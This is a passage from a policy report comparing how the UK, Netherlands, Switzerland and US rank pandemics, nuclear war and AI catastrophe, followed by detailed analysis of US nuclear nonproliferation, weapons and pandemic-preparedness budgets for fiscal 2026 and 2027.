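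Switzerland puts deliberate acts on a separate grid. The specialists thought the likelihood of these acts was too hard to estimate, so they judged plausibility instead, based on whether anyone has the intent and ability and whether the plan is technically feasible. None of the top ten risks by expected loss is a deliberate act. Armed conflict is on the grid for deliberate acts, and the brochure names armed conflict and pandemics as the two most damaging hazards to society. The armed conflict scenario involves cyberattacks, sabotage and missiles fired from the ground, but no nuclear strike. The nuclear hazards on the Swiss list are a power station accident, a dirty bomb at a railway station and an attack on radioactive material in transport.

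AI is not among the 44 hazards, largely because of the selection rules. The Swiss office chooses hazards that could occur in Switzerland and have already caused disasters or serious damage, there or abroad. A catastrophe caused by advanced AI has no precedent, so it is excluded however likely specialists think it is. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably approve of requiring a precedent, while Leigh would object that a country following this rule will prepare for a type of disaster only after one has happened somewhere.

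### American lists

The United States has published something closer to a briefing than a register, the *2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (ODNI, 2026). The director of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the country's spy agencies, presented it to the Senate intelligence committee on 18 March 2026. In her opening statement, Gabbard (2026) called it the agencies' joint assessment of threats to American citizens, territory and interests, and said it followed a structure of priorities already laid out.

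The ODNI's 2026 threat assessment looks only a year ahead. *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment* (Wang, 2026) describes the assessment's three broad categories as the homeland, technological challenges and "diverse threat vectors". The main homeland concerns are drug cartels, migration and terrorism. AI is in the technology category with quantum computing, as a critical emerging technology.

Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) describes AI as a major subtheme of the intelligence report, although the headline suggests that AI rose in a ranking of threats. The article highlights AI's use in combat and its importance to economic competition. A government can treat AI as a leading concern for these reasons without particularly worrying about losing control of it. The intelligence report is evidence that Washington fears an AI catastrophe only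 if its passages on AI are about one.

The US government has also paid for a study that covers all three risks. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess such risks. RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the government, wrote the resulting *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024), which also covers climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroid and comet impacts. The judgements are those of RAND's researchers, so they are advice to the government rather than its own ranking.

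### Declarations and what they rank

International declarations use stronger language than any of these documents. In January 2022 the leaders of the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France said jointly that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They described avoiding war with one another and reducing strategic risks as their "foremost responsibilities". The statement was about nuclear weapons, and nobody drafting it had to weigh them against disease or AI, so "foremost" may not mean that these governments rank nuclear war above either.

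The main text on AI is the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, from the first international summit on AI safety. Twenty-eight countries and the EU agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident. The signatories included the United States, China, Britain, the Netherlands and Switzerland. The last three keep scored lists of national dangers but have not scored an AI catastrophe. The Dutch list is older than the declaration, but Britain and Switzerland have revised theirs since.

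Whether a government signs an international statement can be a poor guide to how seriously it takes a risk. Britain and the United States declined to endorse the statement from the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. The British government said this was partly because the text did too little on national security, so its refusal is weak evidence that it had stopped worrying about AI. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement names pandemics, nuclear war and AI together, but no government issued it.

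### How often all three share a scale

None of the three scored national assessments puts a pandemic, nuclear war and an AI catastrophe on one scale. The UK and the Netherlands score a pandemic and a nuclear strike between other countries, while Switzerland scores only a pandemic. None of them scores an AI catastrophe, more because of how the lists are made than because of any finding that the danger is small.

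The charge that governments contradict their own ranking is therefore easiest to test for pandemics, which are at or near the top of every scored list. Governments have stated AI's priority mostly in declarations and strategies, which don't establish whether it should get more or less money than pandemic preparedness. The view that governments have a true ranking has a related problem, because the published documents of Britain, the Netherlands and Switzerland contain no sign that officials compared pandemics, nuclear war and AI. A classified comparison could exist, at least in Britain.

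| Government | Document and kind of statement | Pandemic | Nuclear war | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | National Risk Register, July 2026; scored | Impact 5, likelihood 4; joint highest | Strike between other states: impact 4, likelihood 3. Attack on the UK: no public score | Chronic risk; no score |
| Netherlands | National risk analysis, 2022, still in force in June 2026; scored | Catastrophic, somewhat likely; in an unordered top nine | Saudi–Iranian use: very serious; outside the top nine | AI-based cyberattacks a latent threat; no score |
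| Switzerland | National risk analysis, February 2026; ranked by expected loss | First | No entry | No entry |
| US | Annual Threat Assessment, March 2026; list in three categories | No rank | No rank | Critical emerging technology; no rank |
| US, Russia, China, UK, France | Joint statement, January 2022; declaration | Not covered | Among their "foremost responsibilities" | Not covered |
| 28 countries and the EU | Bletchley Declaration, November 2023; declaration | Not covered | Not covered | Possible "catastrophic" harm; no rank |

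## Nuclear risk: spending on weapons and on threat reduction

US intelligence agencies do not rank the threat of nuclear war, but the US budget shows in unusual detail how the government divides spending between nuclear weapons and threat reduction. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, has accounts for both. The Pentagon pays separately for the missiles, submarines and bombers that carry the warheads, so NNSA's budget covers only part of the cost of the arsenal.

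### Two accounts in one agency

For fiscal 2026, Congress enacted $20.38 billion for Weapons Activities, which funds warheads and the laboratories and factories that support them, and $2.37 billion for Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation, which funds threat reduction. The President's request for fiscal 2027 would raise weapons funding by 35 percent, to $27.44 billion, and nonproliferation funding by 1 percent, to $2.39 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026).

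Congress also gave NNSA $3.89 billion outside the annual budget, all of it for weapons, in the 2025 tax and spending law, which it passed through reconciliation, a special procedure for budget bills. NNSA has until the end of fiscal 2029 to use the money but planned to obligate most of it in fiscal 2026. Published totals for fiscal 2026 differ because some include this money. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production*, puts weapons funding for that year at $24.2 billion, which matches the annual sum plus the one-off money. The request is 13 percent higher than that total.

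In the regular budget for fiscal 2026, Congress gave weapons $8.60 for every dollar it gave threat reduction. Adding the one-off money raises the ratio to 10.3 to 1, which is slightly too high for a single year because NNSA will obligate some of that money later. The ratio in the fiscal 2027 request is 11.5 to 1. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* projects that both accounts will grow by about 2 percent a year until fiscal 2031, which would keep the ratio at 11.5 to 1.

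| NNSA account, $ billion | FY2025 enacted | FY2026 enacted | One-off money, 2025 law | FY2027 request | FY2027 House committee bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons Activities | 19.29 | 20.38 | 3.89 | 27.44 | 22.07 |
| Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation | 2.40 | 2.37 | 0 | 2.39 | 2.08 |
| Naval Reactors (ship propulsion) | 1.95 | 2.13 | 0 | 2.39 | 2.39 |
| Federal salaries and expenses | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
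| Total | 24.14 | 25.40 | 3.89 | 32.80 | 27.07 |
| Weapons to nonproliferation | 8.1 to 1 | 8.6 to 1 | 10.3 to 1 when added to FY2026 | 11.5 to 1 | 10.6 to 1 |

About half of the proposed rise in weapons funding would go to modernising production. The largest item there is plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear warheads. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fiscal Year 2027 Defense Budget Request Briefing Book* puts the one-year increase for plutonium work at $1.6 billion, about two thirds of the entire nonproliferation account. NNSA also plans to run seven warhead modernisation programmes at once.

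The House Appropriations Committee reported a bill in May 2026 that would give NNSA $27.07 billion, 17 percent below the request. The committee said resources were tight and noted that NNSA had $2.61 billion in weapons money it hadn't yet committed. The bill would still raise annual weapons funding 8 percent above the fiscal 2026 level while cutting nonproliferation by 12 percent. On nonproliferation, the committee said it wanted to reduce other countries' long-term dependence on the United States. Senate appropriators had not reported a bill by 14 July. Defence bills in both chambers would authorise almost everything NNSA asked for, but they provide no money.

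### Inside the nonproliferation account

The nonproliferation total barely moves, but the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation*, the detailed justification for the account, shows large changes underneath.

| Programme | What it does | FY2026 enacted, $ million | FY2027 request, $ million | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Material Security | Protects nuclear and radioactive material from theft, catches smugglers | 525 | 391 | −26% |
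| Material Management and Minimization | Converts reactors away from weapons-usable uranium, removes material from other countries, manages surplus plutonium | 328 | 266 | −19% |
| Nonproliferation and Arms Control | Supports export controls, international inspections and treaty verification | 212 | 214 | +1% |
| Research and development | Builds sensors that detect weapons programmes and nuclear explosions | 809 | 819 | +1% |
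| Nuclear Counterterrorism and Incident Response | Runs emergency teams, traces the origin of nuclear material, studies terrorist devices | 531 | 686 | +29% |

Together these five programmes would lose $30 million. The account would still grow by $23 million, mainly because NNSA covered part of its fiscal 2026 costs with $49 million left over from earlier years, which reduced that year's new funding. Pension payments for former contractor staff would also rise from $0.5 million to $14 million.

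Global Material Security has three parts, and each would lose 25 to 29 percent of its funding. The largest, Radiological Security, removes or guards radioactive sources used by hospitals and industry. A terrorist could put these in a dirty bomb, which scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. By the end of 2025 the program had eliminated 389 of the 436 American blood irradiators that contain caesium. The second part helps foreign sites prevent theft and sabotage, and the third gives foreign police and border forces radiation detectors and trains them to investigate smuggling.

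These cuts look lasting, although the Department of Energy says they are mostly a matter of timing. Congress gave the programme more for fiscal 2026 than the President had requested, and the extra will pay for projects that run through fiscal 2027. That would explain one year of lower funding, but the department projects that funding will reach only $423 million by fiscal 2031, which is 20 percent below the 2026 level and 14 percent below the 2025 level, before adjusting for inflation.

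Some of the work may get cheaper for the department. It wants partner countries to pay a larger share, and it says detectors for patrols away from official border crossings typically cost a fifth as much as the fixed monitors it used to install. But it also argues in the same document that work abroad "greatly reduces the investments needed to combat these threats at home". By that reasoning, cutting Global Material Security will eventually make the emergency programme more expensive.

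The new money goes to the emergency programme. Its best-known part is the Nuclear Emergency Support Team, a group of scientists and technicians who deploy to find a nuclear device, help disable it and measure contamination. The team's funding would rise from $268 million to $321 million, partly to catch up on training it put off in fiscal 2026. Funding for nuclear forensics, which traces where material or a bomb came from, would rise by 32 percent. Funding for the study of improvised devices would rise by 35 percent. This study includes assessing whether AI models could help a state or group build a weapon, work that could equally be counted as AI safety spending.

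Part of the fall in funding for Material Management and Minimization is a transfer to the weapons account, which is taking over a plutonium facility at the Los Alamos laboratory to support pit production. An executive order in May 2025 also largely halted NNSA's programme to dilute and dispose of surplus plutonium from the arsenal. NNSA is now reclassifying some surplus plutonium as vital to defence, for use in warheads and reactor fuel.

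Most of this account addresses threats from terrorists and from states that don't yet have nuclear weapons. The budget lines most relevant to war between nuclear-armed countries are Nonproliferation and Arms Control and the satellite and ground sensors that detect nuclear explosions. Those come to about $533 million in the fiscal 2027 request, and some of that supports export licensing and military missions. Verification experts also have less to verify now that New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range weapons, has expired. According to Small Wars Journal, there is no sign of imminent talks among the United States, Russia and China. NNSA is still refurbishing a test site in Texas where it can practise monitoring warheads for a possible future treaty.

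### Staff

NNSA's request would fund 1,992 full-time-equivalent federal staff from its salaries account. They oversee contractors that employ about 60,000 people, or roughly thirty for each federal employee, mostly at eight laboratories, plants and other sites. These contractors have their own interest in the size of the budget. The federal total covers oversight of both weapons and threat reduction, so it can't be used to compare how staff and money are divided between the two.

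The Department of Energy lost 3,050 federal employees in 2025, according to *DOE’s FY27 Budget Request*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). That figure covers the whole department, with no separate number for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). FAS calculates that the fiscal 2027 request implies 7 percent more NNSA posts than the fiscal 2026 estimate. But the 2026 figure includes empty positions, so the number of people NNSA would have to hire is probably larger. FAS expects hiring to be slow because the best former employees are unlikely to return and some recent vacancies at the department have stayed open for months. Senators raised cuts to nonproliferation staff with NNSA at a hearing in April.

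### Threat reduction outside NNSA

The Pentagon, now also called the Department of War, has its own programme, Cooperative Threat Reduction. The US government set it up to secure and eliminate nuclear material in the former Soviet Union, and it now works with partner governments around the world. Congress enacted $282.8 million for it in fiscal 2026, and the President requested $221.3 million for fiscal 2027, 22 percent less, according to the Department of War's *FY2027 Security Cooperation Justification Book*.

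The Pentagon's programme also covers chemical and biological weapons, and the justification book doesn't break down the money by type of weapon. Counting all of it as nuclear therefore overstates spending on nuclear threat reduction, and some of it would fit equally well under pandemics. Even with all of it included, the programme and NNSA's nonproliferation account together fall slightly, from $2.65 billion enacted to $2.61 billion requested, while the weapons account grows by a third.

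The State Department handles the diplomacy and pays American contributions to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries aren't diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. A total for the United States that covers only NNSA and the Pentagon is therefore somewhat too low. NNSA also supports the IAEA directly with technology and expertise. Member states must contribute to the IAEA's regular budget, which pays for the inspections, but most of its work on protecting material from theft and sabotage depends on voluntary donations to the Nuclear Security Fund. Donors can reduce these whenever they like, so funding for nuclear security is less dependable than funding for inspections.

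Inspectors sometimes lack access rather than money. Small Wars Journal reports that the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 ended the IAEA's continuous monitoring there. NNSA's budget includes work on technology to verify what Iran still has, but that spending can't restore the inspectors' access.

### What nuclear-armed states spend on weapons

*Premeditated* (2026), the annual spending report from the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states spent $118.8 billion on nuclear weapons in 2025, 19 percent more than in 2024. The United States accounted for 58 percent of the total.

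| Country | ICAN estimate for 2025, $ billion | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 69.2 | Energy Department money that Congress granted, plus a Pentagon request |
| China | 13.5 | Assumed 4% of estimated military spending |
| United Kingdom | 12.6 (£9.6 billion) | Defence ministry accounts for 2024-25, less conventionally armed submarines |
| Russia | 9.5 | 2021 estimate, raised by 6% a year |
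| France | 7.7 (€6.9 billion) | Official deterrence budget |
| India | 2.8 | Twice the estimated spending on delivery systems |
| Pakistan | 1.5 | Assumed 10% of military spending |
| Israel | 1.2 | Assumed 5% of military spending, adjusted for recent wars |
| North Korea | 0.7 | Assumed shares of national income and military spending |

ICAN campaigns to ban nuclear weapons, but it explains its methods for each country. Those methods vary widely in quality, and the British and French figures are the most reliable. Britain's defence ministry reported spending £10.9 billion on its nuclear enterprise in 2024-25, and ICAN subtracted an estimated £1.3 billion for nuclear-powered submarines that carry conventional weapons. The French budget has a separate line for deterrence, but it leaves out the Rafale aircraft, which can carry nuclear or conventional weapons, so the true cost is higher. In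 March 2026 President Macron announced that France would increase its arsenal, and ICAN expects France to spend €58.4 billion on nuclear weapons from 2024 to 2030.

ICAN's figure for the United States combines $20 billion that Congress granted to NNSA with $49.2 billion that the Pentagon requested. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counts only requests, which total $87 billion for fiscal 2026 and $98 billion for fiscal 2027. The Pentagon accounts for $71 billion of the 2027 total. These totals cover later years than ICAN's, so the two estimates don't contradict each other.

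China and Russia publish too little for outsiders to make more than a rough guess at their nuclear spending. ICAN assumes that China spends 4 percent of its military budget on nuclear weapons, a share taken from estimates that date from 2011 and 2020, although China has since deployed a new submarine-launched missile. Each additional percentage point would add $3.4 billion. For Russia, ICAN used to assume a 13 percent share, but it dropped that method after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, reasonably judging that most of the new money was for conventional war. If the 13 percent share still held, Russia would have spent about $25 billion in 2025, and the world total would be $134 billion. Estimates of Russia's spending are too rough to support a precise comparison with Britain, although ICAN's table puts Britain ahead.

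ICAN's report doesn't estimate spending on threat reduction, so it can't show whether other governments favour weapons as heavily as NNSA does. Much of this spending would be hard to find anyway, because guarding a country's own warheads and material probably falls under ordinary defence or energy spending.

### Whether deterrence counts as protection

All these comparisons separate weapons from threat reduction, and many officials would object to that. Williams (2026), the head of NNSA, told a House subcommittee in April 2026 that the United States faces two near-peer nuclear adversaries for the first time. The argument for deterrence is that an enemy will not attack if it expects to be destroyed in return. This works only while the enemy believes that the warheads function and that enough of them would survive a first strike. Maintaining that belief costs money because components age and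 submarines have to stay hidden. Allies who trust American protection also have less reason to build their own bombs, so the weapons may help prevent proliferation too. If this is right, a government that let its arsenal decay would make war more likely, perhaps without anyone noticing until a crisis.

The main evidence that nuclear deterrence works is that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. This is hard to interpret because there is only one history to observe and, as Mueller argues, the great powers might have avoided another world war even without nuclear weapons.

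American agencies don't draw a firm line between deterrence and threat reduction. The Department of Energy says its nonproliferation account works with weapons and naval reactors to deter attack, and that the stockpile is "not enough on its own". The Defense Threat Reduction Agency is the Pentagon agency that runs Cooperative Threat Reduction. The mission statement in its *FY 2025 Agency Financial Report* (2025) covers both deterring strategic attack and reducing the threat from weapons of mass destruction.

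Opponents of deterrence think the weapons are the danger. ICAN says that nuclear-armed governments cite a hostile world to justify their arsenals but take no responsibility for making it hostile. Some of these governments keep weapons ready to launch within minutes, which leaves little time to discover that a warning was false. Britain's risk register includes a nuclear miscalculation, which only a country with weapons ready to use could make. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which doesn't campaign for abolition, also raises concerns about future use in its 2026 yearbook, because all nine nuclear-armed states are modernising their arsenals and several are changing their doctrines. In June SIPRI warned that risks were growing as governments turned to deterrence, according to DW's *SIPRI* (2026).

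If deterrence counts as protection, Russia and China can make the same argument for their arsenals, yet the Department of Energy lists the expansion of those arsenals among the threats that its nonproliferation programmes must meet. Defenders of deterrence can reply that the balance keeps the peace, so the arsenals on both sides help. That argument justifies having enough weapons to retaliate, but it doesn't show that a larger or more varied arsenal makes anyone safer. It may even suggest that a country should welcome its rival's modernisation, which no government does.

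Whether the $7.06 billion that NNSA wants to add counts as protection depends on what it would buy. Some of it would replace ageing parts and factories, and someone who believes in deterrence has good reason to count that. But the request also includes about $100 million for studies of new weapon designs. FAS reports that experts believe one is a warhead for destroying deeply buried targets such as bunkers. Such a warhead might deter a leader who hopes to survive a war underground, but it might also convince that leader that the United States plans to strike first. Someone can therefore accept deterrence in general and still not count this spending as protection.

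Conversely, some spending in the weapons account could be counted as threat reduction. The account contains $1.31 billion for security at nuclear sites, $587 million for moving weapons and material safely, and $91 million for dismantling warheads. Most people who oppose the weapons would still want them guarded. Adding these lines would almost double the threat reduction total, although NNSA dismantles warheads partly to reuse their components in other weapons.

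| What counts as reducing nuclear risk | US total in FY2027 requests |
|---|---|
| NNSA nonproliferation and all of Cooperative Threat Reduction | $2.6 billion |
| The same, plus guarding, moving and dismantling warheads | $4.6 billion |
| The same, plus the rest of NNSA's weapons account | $30 billion |
| The same, plus the Pentagon's nuclear forces | $101 billion |

The largest total is nearly forty times the smallest, although both come from the same budget requests. A believer in deterrence can say that the United States spends about $100 billion a year on preventing nuclear war, which would make it one of the best-funded protective efforts in the world. An abolitionist would count only the $2.6 billion as prevention and say that the other $98 billion makes war more likely. Nobody knows how much a dollar spent on warheads or on radiation detectors changes the odds of war, so subtracting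 one sum from the other would not give the net effort to prevent it.

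## Pandemic preparedness: budgets, staff and emergency money

Few people doubt that vaccines and laboratories protect against a pandemic, so pandemic spending is easier to classify than nuclear spending, where people dispute whether warheads count as protection. It is still hard to total, because the agencies that prepare for pandemics also prepare for hurricanes, nerve gas and anthrax attacks, and their accounts seldom separate these. Much of the money also arrives outside the normal budget, after an outbreak has begun.

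### ASPR's budget

For fiscal 2026 Congress enacted $3,692.6 million for ASPR, the US health department's preparedness agency. The President requested $3,337.1 million for fiscal 2027, a cut of $355.5 million or just under 10 percent, according to ASPR's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee*. Comparing individual budget lines between the two years is misleading because the request moves most of the agency's salaries into a new management line. The second column below applies the same change to the 2026 figures.

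| ASPR line, $ million | FY2026 enacted | FY2026 with salaries moved | FY2027 request | Like-for-like change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA advanced research and development | 1,050.0 | 944.3 | 654.4 | −289.9 |
| Project BioShield | 850.0 | 850.0 | 725.0 | −125.0 |
| Strategic National Stockpile | 1,000.0 | 938.2 | 938.2 | 0 |
| Pandemic influenza | 308.0 | 308.0 | 308.0 | 0 |
| Health care readiness, including hospital grants | 307.1 | 307.1 | 29.8 | −277.3 |
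| Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense (drug supply) | 10.0 | 2.4 | 327.0 | +324.6 |
| National Disaster Medical System | 76.9 | 76.9 | 64.9 | −12.0 |
| Management and smaller programmes | 90.6 | 265.7 | 289.8 | +24.1 |
| Total | 3,692.6 | 3,692.6 | 3,337.1 | −355.5 |

ASPR's summary page, *FY 2027 President's Budget Request*, lists a cut of $395.6 million for BARDA. About $105.7 million of that is pay for BARDA staff, which the new management line would cover. Excluding that pay, the cut is $289.9 million, or 31 percent of BARDA's programme money. The stockpile also appears to lose $61.8 million, but its funding would not actually fall.

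The summary page also misprints the 2026 total as $3,627.6 million, which is the 2025 figure. Subtracting the request from that figure gives a cut of $290.5 million, but the same row of the table lists $355.5 million. The lines in ASPR's operating plan for 2026 add up to $3,692.6 million, which matches the larger cut. The Senate Appropriations Committee also put the final 2026 total at $3.7 billion.

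### What the money buys

BARDA, BioShield and the Strategic National Stockpile pay for successive stages in the life of the vaccines, drugs and tests that officials call medical countermeasures. BARDA's research line pays companies to take these products through late, expensive trials. BioShield then buys the most promising ones, which gives their makers a guaranteed customer where no commercial market exists. The stockpile stores them and replaces them when they expire.

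Only part of this work concerns pandemics. In fiscal 2027 BARDA would work on vaccines and antivirals for the family of viruses that includes Ebola, on new antibiotics and on rapid tests, but also on treatments for burns, radiation sickness and opioid exposure. BioShield's planned purchases range from smallpox vaccine to drugs for nerve agents. The request drops a $10 million programme for "Disease X", the usual name for a dangerous pathogen that nobody has identified yet. Britain's risk register bases its pandemic scenario on this kind of unknown pathogen. BARDA would still fund treatments and vaccine technologies that it could adapt to many threats.

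ASPR's performance targets barely reflect the cuts. BARDA aims to help four new products win a licence in fiscal 2026 and four more in 2027, with 31 percent less programme money. It helped ten in fiscal 2025, so the target may be low. Products also take years to develop, so a cut made now would probably not affect approvals until well after 2027.

The pandemic influenza line would stay at $308 million. The money keeps American factories ready to produce enough active ingredient for 660 million doses of flu vaccine within six months of receiving a suitable virus strain. More than 70 people in the United States have caught H5N1 bird flu since spring 2022.

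The request would cut almost all the hospital money. The Hospital Preparedness Program gives $240 million a year to 62 states, territories and large local governments so that hospitals can cope with surges of patients. The request includes no money for the program but keeps $28 million for a network of hospitals that treat the most dangerous infections. ASPR says the budget gives priority to critical preparedness and response capabilities, but in the same document it calls the funding line that includes these grants critical to readiness for such surges.

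The biggest increase goes to Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense, which, despite its name, would mostly pay for a reserve of pharmaceutical ingredients and for bringing drug manufacturing back to the United States. That would help in a pandemic if foreign suppliers stopped exporting, but it would help just as much in a trade dispute or after a hurricane. The request for the rest of ASPR is $680 million, or 18 percent, lower than the 2026 sum.

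Congress has already rejected many of these cuts once. For fiscal 2026 the President requested $2,825.9 million for ASPR, and Congress enacted 31 percent more, including money for the hospital grants he had wanted to end. Anyone using the budget to judge the government's priorities therefore has to distinguish the President's from Congress's.

For fiscal 2027, the two branches agree more about hospital preparedness funding. The House Appropriations Committee says its bill would add $105 million for developing and buying medical countermeasures. But the bill would cut hospital preparedness by $237 million, leaving ASPR's budget $44 million lower overall, according to the trade publication R&D World. The Senate committee released its own health bill in November, according to KFF's *Senate Committee on Appropriations Releases FY 2027 Department of State, Foreign Operations* (2026). Neither bill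 is law. The current stopgap runs to 11 December 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), a draft dated 8 December, would extend it to 19 March 2027 and provide full-year money for veterans, military construction and Congress, but not for the health department. If it passes, ASPR will spend nearly half the fiscal year mostly at 2026 rates.

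### The agencies' own estimate of need

ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026), published in July, estimates that adequate protection would cost $66.9 billion for fiscal 2025 to 2029, which is $33.5 billion more than flat funding would provide. The estimate covers the development, purchase and storage of countermeasures by four parts of the health department: ASPR, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Food and Drug Administration.

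Press reports gave different totals for the same document. *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reported $53.5 billion over three years, against $20 billion if funding stays flat. The totals agree once 2025 and 2026 are excluded. The document uses the $6.7 billion that Congress enacted for 2025 and the $6.7 billion that the President requested for 2026. Those two years add $13.4 billion to both the need and the flat projection, so the gap arises entirely in 2027 to 2029.

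| Fiscal years | Estimated need, $ billion | If funding stays flat, $ billion | Gap, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 (enacted) and 2026 (requested) | 13.4 | 13.4 | 0 |
| 2027 to 2029 | 53.5 | 20.0 | 33.5 |
| All five years | 66.9 | 33.4 | 33.5 |

CIDRAP reports that CDC would get 388 percent more over the three years than with flat funding, but ASPR's table implies about 90 percent more.

"Flat" in this document means the President's 2026 request, which was lower than the sum Congress later enacted. ASPR's table lists BARDA, including BioShield and flu, at $1.78 billion a year and the stockpile at $750 million. Congress enacted $2.21 billion for BARDA and $1 billion for the stockpile. Using the enacted sums for those two would shrink the gap only to about $31.5 billion.

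BARDA accounts for more than four fifths of the gap. Officials think it needs $13.7 billion in fiscal 2027, but the comparable request, including salaries and BioShield, is about $1.8 billion. John Knox, the acting head of ASPR, signed the forewords to both the estimate and the request. The two figures don't strictly contradict each other, because the estimate leaves out competing priorities and is explicitly not a substitute for a request. Agencies also tend to give high figures when asked what they need without a limit. But the gap is still evidence for the underfunding view, since the government's own specialists say appropriations have never met all their requirements.

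The stockpile estimate is probably too low. ASPR scaled back its earlier figures for four vaccines and treatments against anthrax, smallpox and Ebola because they were out of line with past appropriations and manufacturing capacity. It also says the new figure would maintain the current inventory but not expand it to the required levels. Because the estimate of need is partly based on past budgets, it can't independently test whether the budget is adequate.

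The stockpile's costs also rise when products that BARDA helped develop move to it from BioShield. Two moved in fiscal 2025, and up to eleven more should follow by 2029. ASPR estimates that replacing expiring doses of these products would cost $784 million in fiscal 2027, out of the $938 million requested for the whole stockpile. ASPR warns that without this money, products with no other buyers may disappear and the government will lose what it spent developing them.

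About 65 percent of the five-year need is for emerging infectious diseases and technologies that work against many threats. The rest includes anthrax, smallpox, chemical weapons and radiation. The estimate leaves out Pentagon programmes and the drug supply office for which ASPR requested its biggest increase. Prashant Yadav, a specialist in medical supply at the Council on Foreign Relations, told CIDRAP that the estimate also lacks a cohesive plan, so agencies would have trouble choosing priorities if Congress granted only part of the money. The law requires an updated estimate every March. The previous one went to Congress in March 2024.

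### Narrow and broad American totals

The widest count of American spending is the White House Office of Management and Budget's *Report to Congress on Biodefense Activities* (2023). Departments listed everything that supports the national biodefense strategy, and estimated the relevant share of programmes that also had other purposes. The total was $12.1 billion enacted for fiscal 2022 and $11.3 billion requested for fiscal 2023, across 16 departments and agencies. The health department accounted for 59 percent of the request and the Pentagon for 15 percent.

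These totals exclude classified work and the emergency money that Congress approved for Covid-19 in fiscal 2020 and 2021. They also exclude President Biden's separate proposal for $88.2 billion over five years to prepare for future biological threats, which Congress did not fund. The 2022 figure was unusually high because of the Omicron wave. Officials couldn't assign $2.9 billion of the 2023 request to a particular purpose, such as detection or response, and the budget office called its own categories dated and overlapping.

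The budget office's method would give a different total now. The second-largest change since the 2023 edition is the Trump administration's closure of the US Agency for International Development as an independent agency in 2025. The report had attributed $1.2 billion of the 2023 request to that agency. The law calls for such a report with every budget, but the 2023 edition still gives the best-documented total.

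| What counts as pandemic and biodefense spending | Fiscal year, enacted | $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| ASPR | 2026 | 3.7 |
| ASPR and CDC's preparedness and response line | 2026 | 4.6 |
| Countermeasure work at ASPR, NIH, CDC and the Food and Drug Administration | 2025 | 6.7 |
| Biodefense across the whole government | 2022 | 12.1 |

The $4.6 billion in the second row is the closest to a narrow count, since it covers the two budgets whose main purpose is readiness for health emergencies. It includes some spending unrelated to pandemics, because both budgets cover disasters of every kind, but it omits the $781 million that CDC received for emerging and animal-borne infections. The broadest total is about two and a half times the narrow one, compared with nearly forty times for nuclear risk, so the choice of what to count affects the pandemic total much less.

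### CDC, staff and cancelled contracts

CDC does much of the work of detecting outbreaks and passes a large share of its money to state and local health departments. Congress enacted $9.23 billion for CDC's core public health programmes in fiscal 2026, slightly less than in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) Funding Overview* (2026). Most of that money goes to areas other than preparedness, such as HIV, cancer screening and injuries. Funding for preparedness and response fell from $938 million in 2025 to $913 million in 2026.

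The President requested $5.49 billion for CDC in fiscal 2027, a cut of 41 percent. Part of that cut is because the request would also move several large programmes to other parts of the health department. On the government's like-for-like figures the cut is 18 percent, but that comparison is imperfect because some of the programmes would shrink or end after they moved. The House bill would give CDC $8.1 billion.

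These totals don't show the administration's cuts to CDC's staff since 2025. In March 2025 the health department announced that it would cut the agency's workforce by about 2,400 people. It later reinstated several hundred of them. In October, during a government shutdown, it sent more than a thousand new dismissal notices and withdrew many within days. The announced cuts are therefore a poor guide to how many people CDC lost. The 2026 appropriations law requires the department to keep enough staff to carry out its legal duties, but doesn't set a number.

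The department has also cancelled grants that Congress had already funded. By 13 May 2026 it had terminated 444 CDC grants with $5.78 billion still unspent, according to the Congressional Research Service. The unspent money exceeds ASPR's annual budget. The law now requires three days' notice to the appropriations committees before a grant is terminated, which gives Congress little time to object.

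ASPR's budget has 950 full-time equivalent posts in each of fiscal 2025, 2026 and 2027, even though the 2027 request would abolish several programmes. BARDA has 268 of the posts, and its staff also run BioShield and the flu programme, which have none of their own. BARDA's staff therefore oversee about $8 million of 2026 money per post, nearly all of which goes to companies and other outside organisations. The stockpile has 181 posts and the drug supply office has 25. If Congress granted the $327 million requested for drug supply, that office would manage about $13 million per post.

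In August 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced that BARDA would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Three months earlier his department had cancelled a contract with Moderna for an mRNA vaccine against bird flu. Kennedy argued that these vaccines protect poorly against upper-airway infections. Their great advantage in a pandemic is speed, because a company can redesign one as soon as it has the genetic sequence of a new virus. Moderna gave the first volunteer its Covid-19 vaccine in March 2020, about two months after Chinese scientists published the virus's sequence.

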